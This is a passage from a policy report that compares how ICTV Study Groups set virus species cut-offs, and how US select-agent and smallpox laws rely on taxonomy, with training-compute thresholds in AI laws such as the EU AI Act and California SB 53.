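The two sides disagreed even about whether anyone had used the polythetic definition. In the 2017 exchange, Gibbs wrote that "no virus species was ever defined using" van Regenmortel's definition. Van Regenmortel had written a year earlier that Study Groups had used it successfully to establish many species. But in 2012, while the definition was in force, he had complained that Study Groups were ignoring it and creating large numbers of species from a percentage of genome similarity alone. *Poliovirus* was also merged before monophyly entered the definition, because the Executive Committee already required monophyly as a matter of policy.

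The 2013 wording has not prevented reliance on a single criterion either. Smith and colleagues take "multiple criteria" to mean that the members of a species "match one or more defining criteria", usually measures of genetic similarity. They recommend using as many criteria as possible but require them to be congruent, meaning that they should all identify the same viruses. A polythetic definition is useful when criteria conflict, because it can include a virus that meets most of them but fails one. If the criteria always identify the same viruses, every member meets every criterion and the class is monothetic. The ICTV has therefore moved away from polythetic classes in practice as well as in wording.

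The growing use of genomes helps explain the change. Gibbs (2013), in *Viral taxonomy needs a spring clean; its exploration era is over*, wanted every official species linked to one reference genome. The Code now requires a public genome sequence for a representative virus of each species, but does not require information about its hosts or the disease it causes. The number of species has more than tripled since 2018, although van Regenmortel predicted in 2017 that the new definition would "severely impede the creation of new virus species". Virologists often know too little about the biology of viruses found only as sequences to apply the list of properties that van Regenmortel had in mind.

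Some biologists think the definition still leaves too much room for choice. Peterson (2014), in *Defining viral species*, welcomed the emphasis on monophyly but thought that virus species depended more on tradition and popular opinion than on quantitative evidence. Peterson wanted a single criterion: whether a lineage is evolving independently of others. The paper *Cowpox virus* makes a related complaint that "multiple criteria" could in theory include facts that are not evolved traits, such as where the virus was found.

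King and colleagues wrote in 2012 that the Study Groups' work on criteria was "ultimately of more immediate significance than any attempt at a general definition". The record supports them, since Study Groups relied on single measures of similarity under both definitions. If a legislature wants an agency to weigh several properties of an AI model, putting the word "polythetic" or "multiple" in the statute will probably not be enough. The statute would have to state how the criteria combine and let someone challenge an agency that relied on only one criterion.

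## How ICTV Study Groups set the criteria for each group of viruses

Most of the people who decide how to tell virus species apart are unpaid volunteers with no vote in the ICTV. *Virus taxonomy and the role of the International Committee on Taxonomy of Viruses* (Siddell, Smith and colleagues, 2023) describes how they are recruited. The ICTV has seven subcommittees, each covering a broad category such as plant viruses or bacterial viruses. The chair of a subcommittee selects a chair for each Study Group, and the Study Group chair then invites other specialists. Based on figures from Smith and colleagues, the 138 groups are responsible for about 127 species each on average.

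The ICTV's Code expects Study Groups to carry out periodic reviews but sets no timetable for them. The current criteria may be in a chapter of the *ICTV Report*, an old proposal or a journal article. Lefkowitz describes plans to gather the criteria into one database and have AI agents apply them to newly discovered viruses.

### From a proposal to an official species

A new species, or any other change to the classification, goes through five steps:

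1. Anyone may write a proposal. It consists of a document with the evidence and a spreadsheet listing each change, and it goes to the chair of the relevant subcommittee, usually by May or June.
2. The subcommittee chair checks it against the ICTV's rules and may suggest revisions. The ICTV also consults every relevant Study Group.
3. The Executive Committee, which has 23 members, reviews the proposal at its annual meeting. It can approve the proposal, reject it or send it back for changes.
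4. The full membership of the ICTV, between 160 and 180 people in recent years, votes early the next year. A simple majority is enough.
5. The ICTV adds the approved changes to its Master Species List, the official list of virus species.

The ICTV posts proposals for public comment at every stage, and the process usually takes nine to twelve months. For example, Kraberger, Opriessnig and colleagues proposed 70 new species of anelloviruses, a family of very small viruses found in many mammals (*Summary of taxonomy changes ratified by the International Committee on Taxonomy of Viruses from the Animal DNA Viruses and Retroviruses Subcommittee*, 2025). They submitted the proposal in June 2024 and revised it in October, and the ICTV announced the result of the vote in March 2025.

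Study Groups write most proposals, but Siddell and colleagues state that the ICTV will consider a proposal whether or not the relevant Study Group supports it. The standard form has space for the group's vote, the Executive Committee's comments and the proposer's response, so later readers can see what the objections were. On one form from the ICTV (2022), seven members of the anellovirus group supported a proposal to rename species and none opposed it.

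According to *The rationale for removing typification from virus taxonomy* (2026), a proposal for a new species, even one from outside the Study Group, has to state the criteria already established for the genus and show that the candidate meets them. Anyone who thinks those criteria are wrong must make a convincing scientific argument for changing them. These requirements make it harder to invent a criterion to suit one virus.

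Proposals are usually settled before the members vote on them. In 2021 the members passed all 290 proposals, according to *Changes to virus taxonomy and to the International Code of Virus Classification and Nomenclature* (2021). The Executive Committee is more likely to reject a proposal. In both 2010 and 2011 it turned down new species proposed by the Study Group for geminiviruses, a family of plant viruses.

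### Many criteria for poxviruses, one number for others

The criteria for poxviruses, the family that includes the mpox virus, are among the most varied. Several of those Lefkowitz lists concern a virus's behaviour: which hosts it infects in nature, which cells it grows in, what its pocks look like and how severe a disease it causes. Others concern immunity, such as whether infection with one virus protects an animal against another. The rest concern the genome, including which genes it has, how they are arranged and how similar certain proteins are. In the genus *Orthopoxvirus*, viruses from different species are less than 96 to 98 per cent identical in a central region of the genome, while isolates of one species are more than 98 per cent identical.

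This resembles the mixed list of properties that van Regenmortel had in mind for a polythetic class. But the list does not specify how many criteria a virus must meet, or which takes priority when they conflict. Even the percentage is a range. Specialists who know the family can use their judgement to settle these questions, which is reasonable in virology. A developer, however, could not tell from such a list whether a law covered its model.

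Begomoviruses, a genus of geminiviruses, are at the other extreme. Whiteflies spread them to crops such as beans, tomatoes and sweet potatoes. For years the Study Group put two begomoviruses in different species if they were less than 89 per cent identical in DNA-A, the part of the genome that all of them have. In the ICTV's record of the 2012 debate, van Regenmortel complained that this one number had produced 178 species. Many of them infected the same plants and caused very similar diseases, so virologists had to add place names to the species names to tell them apart.

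A higher cut-off for the similarity between members of a species makes species narrower and more numerous. Van Regenmortel pointed to the mastreviruses, another genus in the same family, where a cut-off of 75 per cent had led to only 14 species. The begomoviruses would also have had far fewer species with a lower cut-off.

Van Regenmortel had the same complaint about the anelloviruses. Their Study Group had created about 60 species using a cut-off of 65 per cent identity in a single gene, ORF1. King and colleagues replied that viruses with such small genomes and so little in common could hardly belong to one species.

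### Looking for a gap

King and colleagues also argued that the percentages were not arbitrary, because Study Groups look for gaps in the data. They usually compare every pair of viruses in a group, plot how many pairs have each level of similarity, and set the cut-off at a level that few or no pairs have. PASC (pairwise sequence comparison) is a widely used tool for this.

Suppose a group has five viruses, A to E, with these similarities in per cent:

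| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B** | 96 | | | |
| **C** | 95 | 97 | | |
| **D** | 78 | 75 | 77 | |
| **E** | 76 | 74 | 73 | 94 |

Four of the ten pairs are at least 94 per cent similar, and the other six are at most 78 per cent similar. The taxonomist still has to pick a cut-off at or above which viruses belong together, but any cut-off from 79 to 94 per cent gives the same two species, one containing A, B and C and the other D and E.

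Suppose someone discovers virus F, which is 88 per cent similar to A, 86 per cent to B, 84 per cent to C and about 75 per cent to the other two. F joins the first species if the cut-off is 80 per cent and needs a new species if it is 90. If the cut-off is 87, F is similar enough to A but not to B or C, so the taxonomist needs another rule to decide where it goes.

Clear gaps separate some groups of viruses. *Recombination, decreased host specificity and increased mobility may have driven the emergence of maize streak virus as an agricultural pathogen* (2008) describes a search for strains within one species of mastrevirus. The researchers sequenced 83 new genomes and compared them with those already known. Few pairs of genomes were between 92 and 94 per cent identical, so the researchers set the boundary between strains at 93 per cent and counted 11 strains. A similar gap at 78 per cent separates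 mastrevirus species.

Begomoviruses have no such valley. After the Executive Committee rejected its proposals, the Study Group collected 3,123 begomovirus sequences and sorted the closest relatives into 38 groups. It then tested different cut-offs within each group and found that 91 per cent left the fewest "outliers", which are viruses similar enough to two or more species to belong to any of them.

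The Study Group also published rules for outliers. A virus that qualifies for two species goes into the one with its closest match. Matching a single member of a species is enough, even if the virus differs too much from all the others. Under this second rule, F would join A's species at a cut-off of 87. The group left some cases to individual judgement. Two tomato viruses arose when a pair of existing viruses exchanged parts of their genomes, and each is at least 91 per cent identical to both parents. Applying the rules mechanically would have merged the parents' species, although the parents are less than 91 per cent identical to each other.

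The Study Group also changed how it measured similarity when it raised the cut-off from 89 to 91 per cent, so the higher figure need not be stricter or produce more species. A program compares two genomes by lining them up and leaving a gap wherever one lacks a nucleotide that the other has. Suppose two viruses match at 89 of 100 positions, differ at nine and have gaps at two. They are 89 per cent identical if the gaps count as differences, but about 91 per cent identical (89 of 98 positions) if the gaps are left out. *Comparative analysis of Panicum streak virus and Maize streak virus diversity* (2009) had already warned readers to check how a percentage treats gaps before comparing it with the ICTV's cut-offs.

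In one group of begomoviruses from sweet potatoes and related plants, the new method reduced the number of species from 17 to eight. The method of measurement is therefore as much a part of the criterion as the numerical cutoff. The same is true of a compute threshold, because a developer's total depends on what it must count, such as the compute used to generate synthetic data that it then discarded.

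The anellovirus group also changed its method and found a trough at about 69 per cent among 749 sequences. It adopted that figure in place of 65 per cent, abolishing ten of the 75 existing species and moving their viruses into others. Discoveries soon added more species than the mergers had removed, and the family had 173 before Kraberger and colleagues added their 70.

| Group | What the Study Group compares | Earlier cut-off | Later cut-off |
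|---|---|---|---|
| Begomoviruses | Whole genome, or DNA-A if the genome has two parts | 89% | 91% |
| Mastreviruses | Whole genome | 75% | 78% |
| Anelloviruses | One gene, ORF1 | 65% | 69% |

A gap does not always settle where species begin. The begomovirus similarities formed two main peaks, and van Regenmortel thought these could correspond to strains and species, which would have put the boundary between species lower. King and colleagues had already argued that the gaps found with PASC match important biological differences. Their argument supports using the method, but someone still has to decide whether a gap separates strains, species or genera.

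Finding a gap also requires enough viruses to compare. The genus *Agnivirus*, whose members infect single-celled organisms called archaea, has only one known species. *Genus: Agnivirus* (Prabhu and Rinke, 2026) therefore borrows a cut-off of 95 per cent from other viruses of archaea.

Drafters of an AI law could try the same method on AI models, with training compute or test scores in place of genetic similarity. If the models were spread evenly, any cut-off would separate some that were nearly alike. Any gap might not last, because developers who knew the cut-off could build models that fell just below it.

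### The classification of SARS-CoV-2

The Study Group for coronaviruses settled its method before the COVID-19 pandemic. According to Gorbalenya and colleagues, it compares viruses using five domains, or distinct sections, of the proteins that the viruses need to copy themselves. All viruses in the order Nidovirales, which includes coronaviruses, have these five domains. Coronaviruses often exchange pieces of their genomes, but the group believes that they exchange these essential regions only within a species, which helps to keep species separate.

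The group first builds a family tree from the proteins and measures the distance between two viruses along its branches. This distance accounts for repeated changes at the same position, which a simple count of differences would miss. A program called DEmARC then clusters the viruses and searches for the cut-offs that best fit the distances, with separate cut-offs for species, genera and higher ranks. It uses every available coronavirus genome, so the same species cut-off applies to the whole family, whether a species has one known member or hundreds.

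In early 2020, the group added SARS-CoV-2 to a data set that covered 49 species, ten of them not yet official. Only about one in 10,000 of the distances between viruses fell on the wrong side of the species cut-off, and none of these involved the species that contained the SARS virus of 2002–2003. SARS-CoV-2 fell clearly inside that species, and adding it did not change the species' boundaries.

SARS-CoV-2 was an atypical member of its species. In the proteins that the Study Group compared, it differed from other members by a median of 2.6 per cent, compared with 0.16 per cent for the human viruses from the first SARS outbreak. The second figure is so low because that outbreak's viruses and their close relatives in Asian bats make up most of the known members. But the species as a whole was less varied than several other coronavirus species, and a wide gap separated it from neighbouring species.

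Comparing whole genomes would have made the classification less obvious. *A pneumonia outbreak associated with a new coronavirus of probable bat origin* (2020) reports that SARS-CoV-2 was only 79.6 per cent identical to the earlier SARS virus across the genome. Two begomoviruses that different would belong to separate species, unless other viruses linked them. But the same paper also placed SARS-CoV-2 in the existing species, based on seven regions of the virus's proteins. Neither group's cut-off is more correct in general, because each group chose its measure and cut-off together.

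Gorbalenya and colleagues published their decision on 2 March 2020, about three months after the outbreak began. They could act faster than the usual nine to twelve months because placing a virus in an existing species changes nothing in the official classification and needs no vote. If SARS-CoV-2 had required a new species, as the viruses that cause SARS and MERS each did, the official name would have had to wait for a vote by the ICTV's members. An AI regulator could work similarly, applying published criteria to a new model at once and keeping the slower process of consultation and voting for changes to the criteria.

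### Lumpers and splitters

Other Study Groups have inherited species that were defined when virologists knew little about genomes, and these species vary widely in breadth. Smith and colleagues use influenza A to illustrate lumping. All influenza A viruses, with the possible exception of some from bats, belong to the single species *Alphainfluenzavirus influenzae*, whatever animals they infect and whichever versions of the two main surface proteins they carry. Lumpers treat them as one biological unit because any of them can exchange genome segments.

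West Nile virus and Usutu virus are an example of splitting. They belong to separate species because they occur in different parts of the world and differ in their ability to cause disease. The four types of dengue virus share one species, even though they are less closely related genetically than West Nile and Usutu viruses are. All of these viruses belong to the same genus, *Orthoflavivirus*, so the inconsistency is not simply a result of different Study Groups making different choices.

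Simmonds and colleagues compared species in this genus using a single gene, and found that two of them differ by as little as 1.5 per cent while another two differ by 44 per cent. They admit such boundaries are "often arbitrary", but say the system works because most of the older species have stayed the same for decades and virologists are used to them.

Long use is a good defence of a naming system, because virologists can talk about West Nile virus and dengue virus without assuming that the two species are equally broad. A legal classification that placed duties on one company's model but not on a competitor's similar model would need a better reason.

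### Why Study Groups return to a single number

In practice, genetic similarity is often enough to establish a species, although King and colleagues wrote in 2012 that it was "not sufficient on its own". In the Plant Viruses Subcommittee's summary of ratified changes, Zerbini, Ascencio-Ibanez and colleagues (2025) proposed 18 new begomovirus species. Their only justification was that each was less than 91 per cent identical to every established species, and the members approved all 18. Study Groups for viruses of bacteria now typically use a cut-off of 95 per cent. The coronavirus group also uses a single cut-off, which it applies to one distance calculated from five protein domains.

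One reason is that scientists have no other information about viruses known only from their sequences, which Gorbalenya and colleagues describe as the vast majority. An AI regulator would face a similar problem before a model is trained, because nobody can test what it does yet, though the developer can estimate its training compute.

Another reason is convenience. The begomovirus group credits the popularity of its system mainly to its simplicity, and a published number also lets outsiders classify viruses themselves. *Host–anellovirus interactions in an island ecosystem* (2026) describes a survey of animals in Madagascar that recovered 647 complete anellovirus genomes from the mouths of black rats. Using the Study Group's cut-off of 69 per cent, the researchers sorted them into six species without having to ask the group to judge each virus.

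So specialists who are free to weigh many properties often end up with a numerical cut-off, the kind of rule a legislature might have written. But unlike a fixed number in a statute, each cut-off applies to only one group of viruses, and the Study Group publishes the method of measurement with it. Study Groups can also change their cut-offs without any change to the general definition of a species, as the begomovirus, mastrevirus and anellovirus groups have done.

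A drawback of local cut-offs is that a virologist must know that a virus is an anellovirus before applying the anellovirus rule. This is usually easy with viruses, since families differ greatly. A law with separate cut-offs for language models and protein-design models, for example, would first have to define those categories, and a developer whose model fitted both would want to know which rule applied.

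Revising criteria also has a drawback. When the anellovirus group raised its cut-off, the viruses in ten species were reclassified even though the viruses themselves had not changed. A comparable revision to a law could impose new duties on the developer of a model already in use, so the law would need to specify when new criteria take effect and whether they apply to older models.

### Whom the choice of criteria serves

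Murphy warned that people would choose whichever criteria suited them. King and colleagues replied that the 178 begomovirus species dated from earlier years, that the Executive Committee had since resisted adding more, and that the Study Group was reviewing its criteria as a result.

In the review, the Study Group assessed its own work. It changed both the cut-off and the method, but it concluded that classification by sequence was sound and kept a single percentage as the test. The review did not rein in the taxonomists who favored dividing viruses into more species. By 2015 the genus had 288 species, more than any other genus of viruses.

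The Study Group denied any ulterior motive for creating species. It attributed the number of species to real diversity and to a new technique that can recover complete genomes from dried leaves. It also gave evidence that its cut-off reflects biology. Two viruses cause almost identical disease in beans, one in South America and the other mainly in Central America and the Caribbean, and the same kind of whitefly spreads both. They were classified as separate species based on their sequences, and researchers later found that only one of them stays within the plant's phloem, the tissue that carries sugars.

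One example that the Study Group chose itself is weak evidence about nearly 300 species. But Murphy's side had no better evidence that the number was too high, because nobody has an independent count of begomovirus species. The claim that the cut-off follows a gap in nature is also doubtful, since the begomoviruses had no clear valley. The Study Group chose 91 per cent because it left the fewest awkward cases.

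The ICTV's procedure limits the abuse that Murphy feared. A proposer has to apply the published criteria or argue openly for new ones, and the Executive Committee showed in 2010 and 2011 that it would refuse a Study Group. The weakness is that the same people often propose and review. F. Murilo Zerbini and Arvind Varsani, who helped write the proposal for 18 begomovirus species, were already on the Executive Committee in 2023 and are on it now, Zerbini as president. Such overlap is hard to avoid when few people know a given genus well, and nothing suggests that either acted improperly.

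Virologists also have little to gain from the outcome. Those whose proposals succeed automatically become authors of a paper summarising the year's changes, which is at most a mild incentive to propose new species. Specialists who set criteria for AI models, however, could be deciding whether their own employer has to comply with a law. A legislature that copied the ICTV's procedure would therefore need conflict-of-interest rules and would have to give the final decision to people who had not proposed the criteria.

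## What happened when laws on dangerous pathogens used virus taxonomy

In the United States, a virus's name can determine whether keeping it without registering it is a crime. The federal government lists "select agents", the pathogens and toxins it thinks could pose a severe threat to the public. A laboratory that holds one must register, restrict access and send the names of its staff to the FBI for a background check. Violations can bring up to ten years in prison, according to the National Research Council's *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010), a study for the National Institutes of Health. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* notes that no overarching federal law on laboratory safety has enforceable penalties beyond those of this programme, so it matters a great deal which agents are listed.

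In a 2002 act, Congress required the Secretary of Health and Human Services to draw up the list of regulated pathogens, consult scientific experts and review the list at least every two years. The Secretary must consider how a pathogen affects human health, how contagious it is, how well treatments and vaccines work against it, and any other criteria the Secretary considers appropriate. The act does not specify how to weigh these factors. In 2010 the National Research Council found no precise criteria for adding or removing a pathogen, and described the decisions as generally ad hoc.

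A federal panel then scored all 82 select agents and toxins against 20 criteria to choose a top tier that would need stronger security, the trade magazine *Occupational Health & Safety* (2011) reported. Because the experts had already weighed these criteria, a laboratory only has to know which virus it has, so the people who could go to prison for a mistake don't have to make the hardest judgements.

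### Keeping up with new names

The US health department's list, *HHS select agents and toxins* in the Code of Federal Regulations, had 36 entries in August 2026. Its entries are at several taxonomic levels. *Ebolavirus* is a genus, Lassa fever virus is an individual virus, and two entries are subtypes of tick-borne encephalitis virus. The Department of Agriculture keeps lists for threats to animals and plants.

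Apart from *Ebolavirus*, the list uses the ordinary names of viruses instead of the ICTV's species names, so many of the ICTV's changes don't affect it. For example, the ICTV renamed the species *Monkeypox virus* to *Orthopoxvirus monkeypox*, as Lefkowitz shows, but the virus's ordinary name and its entry in the regulation stayed the same.

Ordinary names can cause trouble too. After the World Health Organization renamed the disease mpox, the Federal Select Agent Program's *2023 SA Grams* (2023) told laboratories about the rules for "Mpox virus", a name that does not appear in the regulation. The 2005 edition of the regulation listed "Ebola viruses", but by 2024 the entry was "Ebola virus", which virologists use for only one of several related viruses. In January 2024, the health department proposed in the Federal Register (2024) to name the genus instead, and the Federal Select Agent Program's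 *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* includes the new name among the changes made that December. But the ICTV had renamed the genus *Orthoebolavirus* in 2023, so the new name was already out of date. Another paragraph of the regulation still uses "Ebola viruses".

The December 2024 rule also added a footnote that directs readers to the programme's website for historical and proposed names. Officials can update a web page much faster than they can amend a regulation, which took more than ten months in this case.

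These problems are mostly a nuisance, because a new name does not change which viruses the law covers as long as everyone knows what the old name meant. A change in the boundaries of a species could be more serious. If a law had listed the species *Poliovirus*, lawyers would have had to decide, once the ICTV merged it into *Enterovirus C*, whether the law still covered only the polioviruses or the whole enlarged species. A legislature that refers to someone else's classification should therefore specify whether later changes to it alter what the law covers.

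### Different dangers within one species

Monkeypox virus has two main clades, or branches of its family tree. Clade I has historically caused more severe disease than clade II, according to Medical Daily's *Mpox Clade I 2026* (2026). Both belong to the same species, so a law that relied on species alone would treat them alike.

The US health department changed its regulation to treat the two clades of monkeypox virus differently. The Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) excluded the "West African clade", now called clade II. When that clade caused an outbreak in 2022, the Federal Select Agent Program had to explain in its *2022 SA Grams* (2022) how the old and new names corresponded. The exclusion matters in practice because clade II is far more common in the United States. The CDC (2026), the federal public health agency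 that runs the programme for human pathogens, counted about 2,500 American cases of clade II infection in 2025. By June 2026, the country had confirmed only 23 cases of clade I.

A laboratory can use the clade II exclusion only if it "can identify that the agent is within the exclusion category". An unidentified sample of monkeypox virus therefore stays under the rules. This requirement may also settle some cases that the drafters did not foresee. In February 2026 the CDC alerted laboratories to a recombinant monkeypox virus, which combines genetic material from different parent viruses. A virus with genetic material from both clades would probably remain a select agent, since nobody could show that it belonged to clade II.

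The list treats the two SARS viruses differently, although they belong to the same species. It includes the virus behind the 2002–2003 outbreak but covers SARS-CoV-2 only in laboratory hybrids that include certain genetic material from the earlier virus. If the health department had listed the whole species, *Betacoronavirus pandemicum*, laboratories studying ordinary samples of SARS-CoV-2 would have needed to register.

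The regulation can also treat a strain differently from its closest relatives. A laboratory may submit evidence that a weakened strain does not pose a severe threat and ask the Secretary to exclude it. If someone later restores the strain's ability to cause serious disease, the rules apply again. Genetically modified versions of a listed virus count as select agents unless an exclusion applies.

The ICTV's classification does not make these distinctions because it stops at species. Smith and colleagues call this an omission and write that differences below the species level "can have important regulatory or clinical implications". The health department had to take its clade names from elsewhere. The ICTV is considering an official rank below species, which would give regulators more names, but they would still have to find out which named groups were dangerous.

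### Why a genome does not reveal the danger

In 2006 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the federal government, suggested studying a system that would predict from a pathogen's genetic sequence whether it was dangerous, instead of relying on a list of names. Such a system could in principle cover new pathogens as well as known ones. The National Research Council concluded in 2010 that it was not feasible.

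One reason was that a virus's ability to cause disease and spread depends on its host and environment as well as its genome. A single mutation can make a virus harmless, while many mutations elsewhere in its genome may make no difference. The committee thought that reliable prediction might be decades or even more than a century away, and that for the foreseeable future only experience with a pathogen would show how dangerous it was.

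The other reason was that the government does not list pathogens for their biology alone. It also considers vaccine availability, likely economic damage, public fear and intelligence about possible attackers, none of which is in the genome. The National Research Council therefore called "select agent" a policy designation rather than a scientific description. A better understanding of biology could overturn the Council's first reason but not this one, because a new vaccine can make a virus less of a threat without changing the virus.

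The committee did think that sequences could help with the narrower task of deciding whether a virus was close enough to a listed one to share its name. The regulations did not specify how close it had to be. A researcher studying the first SARS virus, for instance, might have dozens of natural and modified variants, none identical to the original. If the government listed the virus, as it did two years later, the researcher would have to decide which variants to register. Registering too many would waste time and money, and registering too few could lead to prosecution.

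A National Research Council committee recommended that the government clearly define the range of sequences that each listed name covers. The range should include plausible modifications but exclude existing viruses that are not select agents. The committee also recommended that the government consider a formal classification system for drawing these boundaries and weigh its benefits against its cost and complexity. It did not recommend adopting the system, because it had not studied those costs. It still considered a list of names a reasonable basis for the regulations.

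Each listed pathogen would have its own boundary, much as each ICTV Study Group sets its own cut-offs. A sequence inside the boundary would get the listed name, but it would serve only as a diagnostic marker, not as evidence of the ability to cause disease.

Any list of names covers only what people already know about, which is its main weakness. The committee accepted this for pathogens, partly because listing a new one too soon can slow the research needed to fight it. The government left the first SARS virus off the list for years, partly for that reason. The same delay would be harder to accept for AI models, since developers release new ones every few months. However, developers can test a model before releasing it, so a regulator doesn't have to wait until after release to judge the danger.

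Which pathogens a law lists can also affect what scientists study. The National Research Council cites evidence that some scientists may have switched to weakened strains that the rules did not cover. It also cites an estimate that the rules made research on select agents two to five times as expensive, measured by papers per dollar.

### The 85 per cent rule for smallpox

Congress took a different approach to smallpox in 2004. It made unauthorised possession of "variola virus", which causes smallpox, punishable by at least 25 years in prison, and defined the term in the statute itself. The definition in the U.S. Code covers any virus that can cause human smallpox. It also covers any derivative of variola major, one of the two forms of the virus, that contains more than 85 per cent of the gene sequence of either form.

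The National Research Council pointed out that the statute's 85 per cent threshold could mean two different things. It might refer to how much of the variola genome is present, so that a fragment would need to be at least 85 per cent of the full length. Or it might refer to similarity, so that a complete genome would need to match variola's at 85 per cent of positions or more. The statute does not specify which meaning applies or how to compare the sequences.

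If the statute's 85 per cent refers to similarity, it is far too low to separate smallpox from its relatives. The Study Group's cut-off for orthopoxvirus species is 96 to 98 per cent, so a virus 95 per cent identical to variola in the region the Study Group compares would belong to another species but still be well above the statutory figure. The National Research Council reports that several related viruses share about 96 per cent of their protein sequence with variola. These percentages measure different things, but the cut-off and the protein figure are both well above 85 per cent.

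One of those related viruses is vaccinia, the virus in the smallpox vaccine. The biosecurity board warned in 2006 that the definition could make vaccine research a crime and recommended repealing the section. It argued that sequence similarity alone could not meaningfully define a dangerous pathogen.

A cut-off of 98 per cent would exclude vaccinia, but it would also exclude a smallpox virus that someone had altered enough to fall below that figure. Congress may have chosen a low figure to include such altered viruses, though it never explained the definition.

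Besides similarity, the definition required that the virus be a "derivative" of variola major. The health department asked the Justice Department whether that word included viruses that had evolved naturally. Scientists disagreed about how the orthopoxviruses were related, and some thought variola had descended from a virus like cowpox. If "derivative" included natural descendants, a discovery about evolution could have brought another virus under the criminal law.

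The Justice Department rejected that reading in *Scope of the Definition of "Variola Virus"* (2008) and concluded that "derivative" meant a virus that people had made from variola major or its components. It noted that the statute bans producing, engineering and synthesising the virus, which suggests human activity. It added that Congress wanted to control weapons with no legitimate private use, and had ordered a stockpile of smallpox vaccine in the same year. On a broad reading, doctors who gave the vaccine might have been committing a crime.

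Even so, it could not dismiss the broader reading as unreasonable. It settled the doubt with the rule of lenity, under which courts should interpret an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. The opinion guides federal agencies, but a court could disagree. The opinion also did not decide what 85 per cent meant, because vaccinia and cowpox were outside the definition whatever the number meant.

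Researchers probably faced little practical risk of prosecution. The Department of Justice observed that the crime requires knowledge, and that nobody could knowingly possess a natural descendant of variola when scientists had not identified one. But researchers still needed a legal opinion, four years after the act passed, to confirm that they could legally work on a vaccine the government was buying.

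The health department has amended its select agent regulation nine times since March 2005 to add viruses, exclude one clade of monkeypox virus and correct names. Some changes were slow, and the frequent revisions mean laboratories have to keep checking what the law covers. The department could make these changes without a new act of Congress, but only Congress can change the smallpox definition. Twenty years after the biosecurity board called for that definition's repeal, its 85 per cent figure is still in federal law, according to a recent release of the code on the website PolicyRisk.

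## Training-compute thresholds: what they do well and where they fail

Congress never explained how to measure the 85 per cent in its definition of the smallpox virus. Training compute is easier to measure, because developers already estimate it when they plan a model. It is harder to determine how well a compute threshold identifies the models that legislators are worried about.

### A worked estimate

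The usual formula for training compute is C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Processing a token takes about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

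6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP but well below California's 10^26. The model passed the EU threshold after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through its training. Fine-tuning added little. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) put one stage of fine-tuning at 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1 per cent of the total.

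Some models, called mixtures of experts, use only part of their parameters for each token. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on two such models, counts only the active parameters. It also illustrates the hardware method with one short training stage of an earlier model, which used 16 chips for 10,674 seconds. Each chip had a peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second and achieved 30 per cent of it, so the stage took about 1.15 × 10^20 FLOP.

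The two methods often disagree. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the estimates in a pair differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They suggest that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean. An error of this size matters only for models close to a threshold.

### Why legislators chose compute

The European Union's AI Act began as a law about AI systems and their uses. According to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, legislators added rules for general-purpose models, with compute thresholds, after ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations. They needed a test that would work for models that did not exist yet.

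Training compute suits a legal threshold because a developer has to plan and pay for it in advance. Erben and colleagues think a developer typically knows that a model will cross a threshold at least a week before the main training run begins, whereas nobody can test the model's abilities until it has been at least partly trained. Estimating compute also costs little, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model's design. Training costs rise with compute, so a high threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply.

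Compute also roughly predicts capability. Erben and colleagues cite data on 231 language models in which those trained with more compute were generally better at predicting the next token. The relationship is weaker for scores averaged over many practical tasks, and compute does not reliably predict performance on a single task. This is a serious limitation for a safety law, since legislators may care about one particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

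### Thresholds in late 2026

Three American states have adopted a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the newest of these laws, in Illinois, which is also the first to require a yearly independent audit. Most of the law's duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A separate Illinois bill would cover a model that either passes 10^26 operations or has a compute cost above $100 million.

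Researchers have also proposed thresholds for international agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which include numerical thresholds. The proposal with the lowest thresholds would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and regulate it from 10^22 FLOP.

| Law or proposal | Compute threshold | Effect of crossing it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk | In force |
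| European Commission guidelines | 10^23 | One sign that a model is general-purpose | In use, not binding |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Model counts as a frontier model | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Model counts as a frontier model | Enacted |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 10^26 | Model counts as a frontier model | Signed July 2026, takes effect January 2027 |
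| Separate Illinois bill | 10^26, or compute cost above $100 million | Model counts as a frontier model | Introduced February 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26 | Export controls | Abandoned May 2025 |
| Four proposed international agreements | 10^24 to 10^27 | Ban on training | Proposals only |

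The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP would need only 10^25 FLOP a little over three years later. A company could then build an equally capable model and stay outside California's law.

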